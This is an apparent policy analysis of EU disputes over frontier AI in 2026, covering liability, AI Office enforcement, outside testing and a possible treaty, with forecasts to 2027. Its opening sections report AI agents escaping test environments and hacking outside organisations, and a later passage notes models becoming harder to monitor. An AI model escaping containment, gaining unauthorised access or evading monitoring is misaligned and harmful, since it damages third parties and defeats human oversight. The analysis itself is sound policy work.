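They could not ask for too much, because the EPP could also form a majority with the ECR and the two far-right groups. Together these four groups held 377 of the 718 seats, and in November 2025 the EPP had used votes from its right to pass Parliament's position on Omnibus I, which cut companies' sustainability duties. On the AI Omnibus, the EPP worked with the centre instead. That vote is weak evidence of how this Parliament would treat the duties on frontier models, because the final deal did not change them.

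## Who is on each side of the frontier-AI dispute in 2026, and does the public care?

The AI Omnibus left the duties on frontier models unchanged in June 2026. Within weeks those duties were in the news because AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' computers while American companies were testing them. Since then companies, politicians and campaigners have argued over how strictly the EU should enforce its existing rules and whether it should add new ones, above all on who pays when an AI system causes damage.

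### From the hacking incidents to von der Leyen's speech

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, describes two of the incidents. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition that the campaign group WeMove Europe started in August, opens with a third, in which Meta's AI hacked a company.

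On 31 July senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). Two days later the AI Office gained the power to demand information from model makers and fine them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that the Commission sent its first requests about three weeks after that. In his newsletter, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

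Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One likely reason is that the incidents happened during tests, while the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market.

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, von der Leyen warned of AI agents that escape their environments and models that improve themselves, and said Europe should help to "pace the frontier". The phrase came from an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published four days earlier. She cited the companies' own warnings and said that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too" (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*).

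The speech is good evidence that the Commission can adopt a developer's vocabulary within a week, but weaker evidence that Amodei changed policy, since the AI Office was already questioning companies by then. The promises were also modest. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a meeting with the main developers to discuss "ongoing industry efforts" and more work with other countries on testing and early warning, but no new duties for developers.

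### Developers disagree with each other

Amodei wants competing developers to slow their development of more capable models and to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. He also wants an exemption from US antitrust law so that they can coordinate. His best argument is that a company that slows down alone falls behind the others. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that competition already gives developers a reason to build safely, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*.

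Zuckerberg's argument works best when the people harmed are customers, who can switch to another product. The organisations that agents hacked over the summer had not chosen the product. But a slowdown could also benefit the leading companies by holding back their rivals.

A developer that supports a slowdown may still oppose strict EU rules. Altman called for government licences in 2023, after OpenAI had lobbied Brussels for lighter treatment, so public statements are a poor guide to what a developer will ask for in private.

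European companies such as Mistral and Airbus, which called in 2025 for a pause to parts of the Act, have mostly complained about cost. Their strongest argument is that they are already behind American and Chinese competitors and can less easily afford the paperwork. This argument applies better to the high-risk rules than to the top tier of model rules, which only a few very large developers have to follow.

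### Governments and the Commission

US officials argue that slowing down could hand China an advantage. This is a serious objection to a pause that only Western companies observe, but a much weaker one to incident reports or outside tests, which take far less time. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, the Commission has failed to win over President Trump but hopes that the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections, partly on the issues of AI and data centres, will make a global agreement easier.

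The member states showed their position most clearly on liability. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people claim compensation when AI harms them, but later withdrew it. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed "a big reluctance by the Council" during a Parliament debate. The Commission has an interest in blaming the governments for its own decision, and the Council's secrecy makes the claim hard to check. Síkela also gave the best argument against reviving the directive, which is that it would partly overlap with the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive.

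The Commission's president warns of grave dangers, while Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, says the existing AI Act is enough to deal with them. These positions are compatible only if the AI Office enforces the Act vigorously.

### Parliament's groups

MEPs debated this on 22 October. Greens and Socialists said the EU can't leave the rules to the companies. The German Green Alexandra Geese said technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", meaning Amodei's essay. Her Dutch colleague Kim van Sparrentak said manufacturers pay when a phone charger explodes, and asked why AI companies should be different. The Social Democrat Brando Benifei points out that a fine punishes a company without compensating anyone. Victims still have to prove who was at fault, which is difficult when a system acted on its own.

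The conservative EPP is divided. Arba Kokalari, one of the two lead MEPs on the Omnibus, accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" while European developers fall behind. Axel Voss, from the same group, wants international inspections modelled on nuclear energy inspections, with compulsory tests before release, incident reports and liability. He has also criticised the Commission's enforcement of the Act. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the same split across the parties that usually support the Commission.

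MEPs agreed much more about how to deal with the rest of the world. The Liberal Michael McNamara, Kokalari's partner on the Omnibus, said Europe has to talk to China, and the Green Sergey Lagodinsky proposed a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that includes both China and the United States. Calling for a treaty commits an MEP to very little, though, because other governments would have to agree to it first. Sceptics also point out that most leading developers are outside Europe (Euronews, *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU*, 2026).

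### Safety groups, digital-rights groups, unions and protesters

Safety organisations mostly want the EU to use the powers it has. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, together with two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to national leaders in November. They asked for the full range of sanctions, up to fines and removing a model from the market. Their best argument is that the strictest duties now depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs the staff and equipment to check those claims. They also say enforcement would benefit European companies. Uuk's newsletter, which reports the letter, comes from the Future of Life Institute, which has similar aims.

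Digital-rights and corporate-accountability groups also want strict rules, but they trust the companies' warnings less. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails when, in his view, the Commission had joined the industry in removing them. His organisation complained in 2023 that talk of existential risk gave companies access to politicians.

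Trade unions have focused on the workplace. In 2022, the European Trade Union Confederation called for a directive on algorithmic systems at work, which would regulate employers more than AI developers.

The protest groups make the strongest demands. PauseAI wants a moratorium on advanced systems until there are safety protocols that outsiders can verify. WeMove Europe, its partner on the August petition, added demands on data protection, legal responsibility for harm and AI as a common good. These additions widen the petition's appeal but give MEPs no single change to vote for.

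### Money and influence

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on EU lobbying in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, a report by SOMO, a Dutch research centre that campaigns against corporate power. The sum covers all their lobbying on technology rules, so the share spent on AI is unknown. It excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the centre of this year's dispute.

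Safety organisations also have some large donors. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million at the time. The institute works worldwide, so the gift doesn't indicate how much it spends in Brussels.

SOMO argues that the companies' main achievement, with help from think tanks they fund, was to present every new rule as a choice between innovation and decline. One of these think tanks claimed that the AI Act would cost the EU €31 billion over five years. Its parent organisation told SOMO it would have reached the same conclusions without the companies' funding. That may well be true, since companies can fund people who already agree with them.

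The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes a more systematic attempt to track such methods. Researchers from four universities read 100 news stories published between 2023 and 2025 around the AI Act trilogues and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. They looked for 27 patterns of "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to serve companies instead of citizens, and found 249 cases. Two of the most common patterns were "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which includes breaches and contentious readings of privacy, copyright and antitrust law.

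The researchers say they can't show that these attempts took power away from citizens. News stories also cover only what journalists noticed, so they would rarely mention quiet lobbying over a definition. The 249 cases include failed attempts, since a company that says "red tape" and then loses the vote still counts. The study is a useful catalogue of methods, but it can't show how often they work.

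### How much attention is the public paying?

The best recent opinion data come from the polling company Mandate's survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries, which Dessewffy (2026) discusses in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, but only 35% of people in the seven other European countries did. In Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave a neutral answer or didn't know. Dessewffy reads the results as a demand for rules rather than bans, and calls AI a "low-salience but high-intensity issue".

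The question was about AI's general effects, so the answers don't show what people think of the risk that an agent escapes its developer's control. The researchers published results by early August, so most people probably answered before the hacking stories spread. Euronews' *Most Europeans don’t trust Big Tech with their data* (2026), from December, points to a grievance that campaigners could use, but it is about privacy more than safety.

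Protest has grown quickly. Two people came to Pause AI UK's first demonstration in 2023. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands signed up within days in September 2026, after the stories about rogue agents and a widely reported warning of human extinction. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put attendance at the group's London rally on 21 November at about 1,000, though Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported only hundreds. Hundreds marched in London again on 5 December.

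These numbers are much smaller than those of the earlier campaigns. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reports that about 90 people attended the group's rally in Berlin on 1 November. More than 25,000 people protested against ACTA in Germany on one day in 2012, and up to 100,000 against the copyright directive in 2019. WeMove Europe has more than 700,000 supporters. Even if all of them signed its petition, the petition would have only a quarter of the signatures that Avaaz collected against ACTA.

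Most of the protests also put little pressure on the EU institutions. Britain, where the largest took place, has had no MEPs since it left the EU. Protesters in Berlin asked the German government to start talks on an international agreement. Marchers in Paris on 14 November planned to walk from the American embassy to the Chinese one and ask Trump and Xi Jinping for a deal, according to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*. The protests against data centres that Turki (2026) previews in *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide This Weekend* covered more of the continent, but the protesters demanded a moratorium on large sites.

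### Has the attention become pressure on MEPs?

MEPs cited the incidents in the October debate, and several have formally asked the Commission to revive the liability directive. Parliament's constitutional affairs committee backed a proposal for an agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation. Voss's demands are the most telling, because in 2023 he complained that Parliament's draft would cover harmless activities.

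The pressure seems to have come more from the incidents than from voters. Benifei, van Sparrentak and Voss had all worked on AI rules before, and the incidents gave them new arguments. The Snowden leaks helped privacy advocates in much the same way, but in 2013 MEPs had a draft law to vote on. The current Parliament has not yet voted on a binding new duty for frontier developers, so it's unclear how many members' views the incidents have changed.

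### Where this dispute resembles the earlier ones

- An outside event raised attention, as the US website blackout did for ACTA and the Snowden leaks did for the GDPR. Campaigners had prepared their case beforehand but could not choose the moment.
- The best-known companies are American, which makes it easier for opponents to question their motives and gives European firms more weight when they object to the same rules.
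- Companies disagree with each other. Record companies fought Google over copyright, and Meta now opposes a slowdown that Anthropic and OpenAI support.
- Some MEPs want more than the governments will accept, as with GDPR fines.
- Companies have steadier access to the institutions and more money for lobbying than most campaigners.

### Where it differs

- Few people expect the rules to affect them personally. ACTA's opponents feared prosecution for sharing files, and young YouTube users feared losing their videos. Catastrophic risk is more frightening but also more remote, and many Europeans use chatbots every week.
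- Campaigners want the EU to add or enforce a rule. ACTA's opponents needed only a "no", while a liability law needs a Commission proposal, a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of governments.
- Some of the companies under the rules say publicly that development should slow down. This makes it harder to dismiss campaigners as alarmist, but it also lets companies offer voluntary restraint in place of law.
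- The Commission president has accepted much of the campaigners' diagnosis. In 2012 the Commission was defending the treaty they wanted to defeat.
- Many of the next decisions belong to the AI Office, which can open an investigation without a vote. Emails to MEPs can't settle those cases, though MEPs can embarrass the Commission if it does nothing.

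## What do the cases predict for the provisions contested now?

Four questions about frontier AI are still open in December 2026: who pays when an AI system causes harm, how firmly the AI Office will enforce the rules for AI models, who checks what developers say about their models, and whether governments will agree on international inspections. The earlier cases are a rough guide to all four because their outcomes varied with a few features that an observer can check in advance.

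### Rules of thumb from the earlier fights

- If Parliament can only accept or reject a text, a campaign against it can win outright, as with ACTA. If legislators can amend the text, both sides usually get something, as with the GDPR and copyright.
- If Commission officials make the next decision, the side with the technical knowledge has an advantage, as companies did on the Code of Practice. If the Council does, the concerns of a few large governments matter most. Campaigners do best in Parliament, provided they already have allies there.
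- If the public is paying attention and only one side can credibly claim to protect it, that side gains. If both can, as over copyright, attention may help either.
- If companies disagree with each other, legislators can support one industry against another, and nobody can speak for business as a whole.
- If the best-known companies affected are American, their objections carry less weight. The same objections carry much more when European firms take them to their own governments, as Mistral did in 2023.
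- If campaigners want to block a text, protest may be enough. If they want a new rule, somebody has to propose it and get it through every institution, while opponents can simply wait.

Three cases can't prove any of this. ACTA was the only one with an accept-or-reject vote, but also the only one in which campaigners needed just a rejection and business hardly tried to persuade the public. Any of these three features might explain most of the result. All three cases are also famous, so they are a poor guide to the many laws that pass without protest.

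The AI Act partly tested the rules drawn from the earlier cases, and some expectations proved wrong, such as that campaigners would win little without mass protest. The rules are therefore a first guess that should be adjusted to the facts of each dispute. They are also better at predicting who will gain than when.

The forecasts below are the author's inferences from these rules and cover the period to the end of 2027. "High confidence" means at least a four-in-five chance of being right, "moderate" about two in three, and "low" not much better than even.

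### Liability: a worked example

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault led to the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. Soares reports that it expected no agreement soon between Parliament and the Council.

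Without a new law, victims can still use the EU's product liability rules. These let consumers claim compensation for damage from defective products, and legislators updated them in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. The updated rules cover software and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim compensation under them, so Hugging Face, which an OpenAI agent hacked during a test, would have to rely on ordinary national law and prove that OpenAI was at fault.

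Parliament's October debate was partly about this gap. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wants the directive back. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. The Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. Stanciuc also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

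The rules point in different directions for a general law, like the one the Commission withdrew, and a narrow one aimed at the most capable models:

| Condition | Liability in late 2026 | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides next | The Commission, which withdrew the first proposal and blames the Council | Opponents |
| Legal form | Amendable, so legislators could settle on a narrower law | Both sides |
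| Public attention | Hacking incidents in the news, but no mass campaign for liability | Supporters, slightly |
| Unity of industry | OpenAI's chief executive is open to one form of liability, while many firms want fewer rules | Supporters of a narrow law |
| American or European firms | A general law would cover European firms too, a narrow one mostly American developers | Opponents of a general law, supporters of a narrow one |
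| Block or build | Supporters need a new law | Opponents |

The biggest obstacle is getting a proposal. Parliament can ask the Commission for one, but only by a majority of all its members, currently 360 of 718. The EPP, the ECR and the two far-right groups hold 377 seats, leaving 341 for everyone else. Supporters would need at least 19 votes from those four groups even if every other MEP agreed. Axel Voss of the EPP wants liability rules and might bring some colleagues with him, but Kokalari is in the same group. Even a successful request would not oblige the Commission to propose anything.

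If the Commission did propose a law, Parliament would probably add to it and the Council would probably cut it back. Liability is mostly a matter of national law, and governments would probably defend the systems their courts and lawyers are used to, as they defended their old data protection rules in the GDPR talks. The summer's hacking incidents did not remove this reason for the Council's reluctance over liability.

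Public attention could still shift the argument, particularly if it turns from hacked companies to harmed people. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) reports on a November seminar on gaps in EU law held by the Liberal group. Supporters of a liability law can't get a majority without the Liberals. A law to protect children would also be awkward to oppose in public, as companies found when Parliament added the ban on sexual deepfakes to the AI Omnibus.

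Opponents can also claim to serve the public interest. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from 59 European leaders in science, technology and business, argues that the EU is falling behind in capital, computing power and talent. It went to all 27 national leaders in October, and the first of its five priorities is "Simplification over Suffocation". The letter covers much more than liability, but it gives governments a reason to refuse new duties on behalf of European firms rather than American ones.

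The supporters also face a slow process. The GDPR, the AI Act and the copyright directive each took more than two years to pass. The AI Omnibus was much faster because it had a deadline, which a liability law does not have.

The author therefore expects no new EU law on AI liability to be in force by the end of 2027 (high confidence), and no new proposal for a general law by then (moderate confidence). A narrow proposal, on autonomous cyberattacks or harm to children, is more likely than a revival of the 2022 directive. A narrow law would give supporters more than no law would, but much less than they asked for.

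The strongest reason to doubt this forecast is that the Commission alone decides whether to propose a law, and it could change its mind quickly. Von der Leyen has already accepted that the risks are serious, and nearly all Commission proposals eventually become law, though the withdrawn directive did not. The forecast will be wrong if the Commission formally proposes a general AI liability law by 31 December 2027.

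### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand documents from model makers, test their models and require changes. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, including for refusing to answer a request, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials testing a model can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the source code, the servers and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). They can make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did. In urgent cases, they can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. A company that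 receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to reply.

The AI Office's safety unit is small for a team with such powers over some of the world's richest companies. Henna Virkkunen told an MEP that the office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that does the evaluations at 36.

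The Office does have outside help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford, and it has secure channels for whistleblowers and complaints, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If the panel suspects a concrete risk from a model, it can issue a "qualified alert". The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

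The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The makers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model makers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

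The Commission took a harder tone in the autumn. On 11 September a spokesman told developers to "get their house in order", and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the hacking incidents, but Constantin reports that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked in November about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

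The rules of thumb give mixed predictions here. The companies are mostly American and the public has heard about the incidents, which favours strict enforcement. But officials depend on the companies for most of what they know, which works against it. The dispute is also becoming a legal one, where public attention matters less. Lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the hacks took place. A company that received a large fine would make that argument in court, so cautious officials will want a strong case first.

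The GDPR is the closest precedent, and its largest fine came only after five years. The AI Office has less reason for delay, because it doesn't have to coordinate 27 national authorities. But it has to choose its priorities, and people are already pressing it to adopt different ones. In Bertuzzi (2026), *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, Voss hopes the Office will not waste its energy on "niche concerns", while Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns it against focusing only on cyberattacks and loss of control. She has since become co-chair of the forum that advises on the Act.

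The author expects more questions from the Commission, probably at least one official evaluation of a model, and changes that companies agree to under pressure. The author does not expect a fine for breaching the safety duties, or an order to take a model off the market, before the end of 2027 (moderate confidence). Either would show the forecast was wrong, but a fine for a late or misleading answer would not. That kind of fine is more likely because the Commission could impose it without settling whether the Act covers testing.

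The best reason to doubt the forecast is that the Commission has publicly raised expectations and can meet them without another institution's approval. A second hack by a company that had already received questions would make it hard for the Commission to defend waiting longer.

### Who checks the developers' claims?

Most of what the AI Office knows about a model still comes from the company that made it. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that the Code of Practice sets the stages at which developers disclose information, but largely leaves them to decide what is relevant and how much to justify.

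Her examples come from public documents. When OpenAI tested the abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks it refused. This is cautious, but it reflects a judgment that overestimating the model's abilities is better than underestimating them, and OpenAI presented that judgment as part of the method. OpenAI also released the model after finding that its reasoning had become harder to monitor. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute early access to its Mythos 5.1 model, and a few days later Anthropic's chief executive promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

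Several proposals aim to improve the checks. Martino Lena wants the next revision of the Code to include a public list of such decisions, which every developer would have to explain. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a November statement by the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, calls for Europe to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. Safety organisations want officials to verify developers' computing-power figures and test results.

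Some political leaders also support the demand for testing before release. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories, including von der Leyen and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. It calls for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", but it is addressed to companies and does not say who would make the testing mandatory. The leaders who signed in September came from eight EU countries with less than 40% of the EU's population, while a law needs support from countries with 65%. The French, Italian and Polish leaders were not among them.

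Until August, developers decided how much to show the EU. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes OpenAI offering access while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for its Mythos model. Anthropic declined a meeting with MEPs and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, though it later offered the agency access. The Commission can now order a company to give it access to a model, so it could check many claims without a new law. It mainly lacks the staff to do so.

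MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, want industry to draw up the standards. The dispute is therefore more about who decides what counts as passing a test than about whether outsiders should test the models. Companies' technical knowledge gives them an advantage on that kind of question, as it did during the drafting of the Code. Campaigners have an advantage they lacked in the dispute over liability, because the Code already requires outside evaluation, with exceptions, so they need to tighten an existing rule rather than create one.

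The author expects more outside testing by the end of 2027, through the AI Office's own evaluations or a revised Code, with developers keeping a large say over the methods. The author does not expect a law that requires an independent evaluator to approve a model before its release (moderate confidence for both). This outcome would give campaigners more checks without requiring companies to get a licence.

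The main reason to doubt that testing will expand is that developers could refuse to sign a stricter Code. The forecast would prove too high if a revised Code dropped the requirement for outside evaluators, and too low if the Commission proposed compulsory approval before release.

### An international agreement with inspections

The September call also asks UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when AI passes certain capability levels. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. In Parliament, Voss would model inspections on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sergey Lagodinsky would build his restraint treaty on the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme the G7 governments started in 2023.

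Governments and companies have so far agreed to much weaker measures. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A binding treaty would go through the consent procedure, as ACTA did, so Parliament could only accept or reject it. That helped campaigners in 2012 because they wanted a rejection. Most of them now want a treaty, so the procedure would help the treaty's opponents. Those might be nationalist MEPs who dislike international bodies, companies that don't want inspectors, or campaigners who think the inspections too weak. These groups could end up on the same side, as ACTA's opponents did.

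During the talks, MEPs could still threaten refusal to press for stronger inspections. They would also want to see the drafts, but negotiators would find it hard to avoid the secrecy that hurt ACTA, because talks on inspecting AI companies would involve trade secrets and security information.

But governments would first have to agree on a treaty. The ACTA countries broadly shared an aim and still took more than three years from the first formal round to signature. An AI treaty would achieve little without the United States and China, and American officials are wary of slowing down. Virkkunen says the EU is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Von der Leyen expects that working with the new US Congress will take time, according to Uuk's newsletter.

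The author expects more declarations and shared technical work, perhaps including a new international body without powers to inspect, but no binding treaty with inspections by the end of 2027 (high confidence). The best reason to doubt this forecast is that frightened governments can move much faster than trade negotiators, and the heads of several leading developers now say they want a coordinated slowdown. The forecast is wrong if a treaty that gives inspectors a legal right to check frontier developers is open for signature by the end of 2027.

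If a treaty reached Parliament, the author thinks MEPs would probably accept it (low confidence). In October, MEPs from the Greens to Voss supported international rules, but they were praising an idea rather than voting on a text.

### What could overturn these forecasts?

A major accident might matter more than years of lobbying. Outside events seem to have the fastest effect when there is already an open bill or a regulator with powers to use. The Snowden leaks came while MEPs were working on the GDPR, and the Grok scandal while the AI Omnibus was open for amendment. The hacking incidents of 2026 brought formal questions within weeks because the AI Office had just received its powers, but almost five months later the Commission had not proposed a new law in response.

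By that logic, an accident would upset the enforcement forecast first, since officials could order a model off the market within days. Changes to liability would take longer, and a treaty would take longest. But nobody died in any of these events. An AI system that shut down hospitals in several countries would go beyond anything in the three cases, so they are no basis for estimating what would follow. All the confidence levels above assume that nothing on that scale happens.

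Pressure from Washington also has no full precedent in the earlier fights. The US government lobbied on the GDPR, the AI Act and the Code mostly through letters and meetings. The Liberal MEP Michael McNamara told Bertuzzi that the danger now is that the administration "treats this as an attack on US commercial interests". He pointed to its reaction when the Commission moved against American companies under the EU's Digital Markets Act. If the United States answered a fine with tariffs, carmakers and farmers with no stake in AI would ask their governments to settle.

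That would make a large fine or a new liability law even less likely, so it supports both forecasts. But the forecasts could then come true for a reason the rules of thumb leave out, which would make them weak evidence for the rules. American pressure can also backfire. Van Sparrentak has already urged the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" Trump, and in the GDPR and copyright fights, a foreign opponent gave the law's supporters one of their best arguments.

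The change in Parliament's majority is the most direct challenge to the rules, because the expectation that Parliament will want stricter law than the governments comes from earlier Parliaments, in which the EPP could not form a majority with the groups to its right. The change matters a great deal for liability but hardly affects enforcement, which needs no vote. The forecast above already accounts for the change.

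Parties in the new majority do not always vote for what business wants. Most ECR and far-right MEPs abstained on the AI Omnibus, which companies had asked for. Some of them might support liability for American technology companies but reject a treaty that gives an international body new powers. The EPP would have the deciding votes on both, and in October its members disagreed about whether developers need more rules.
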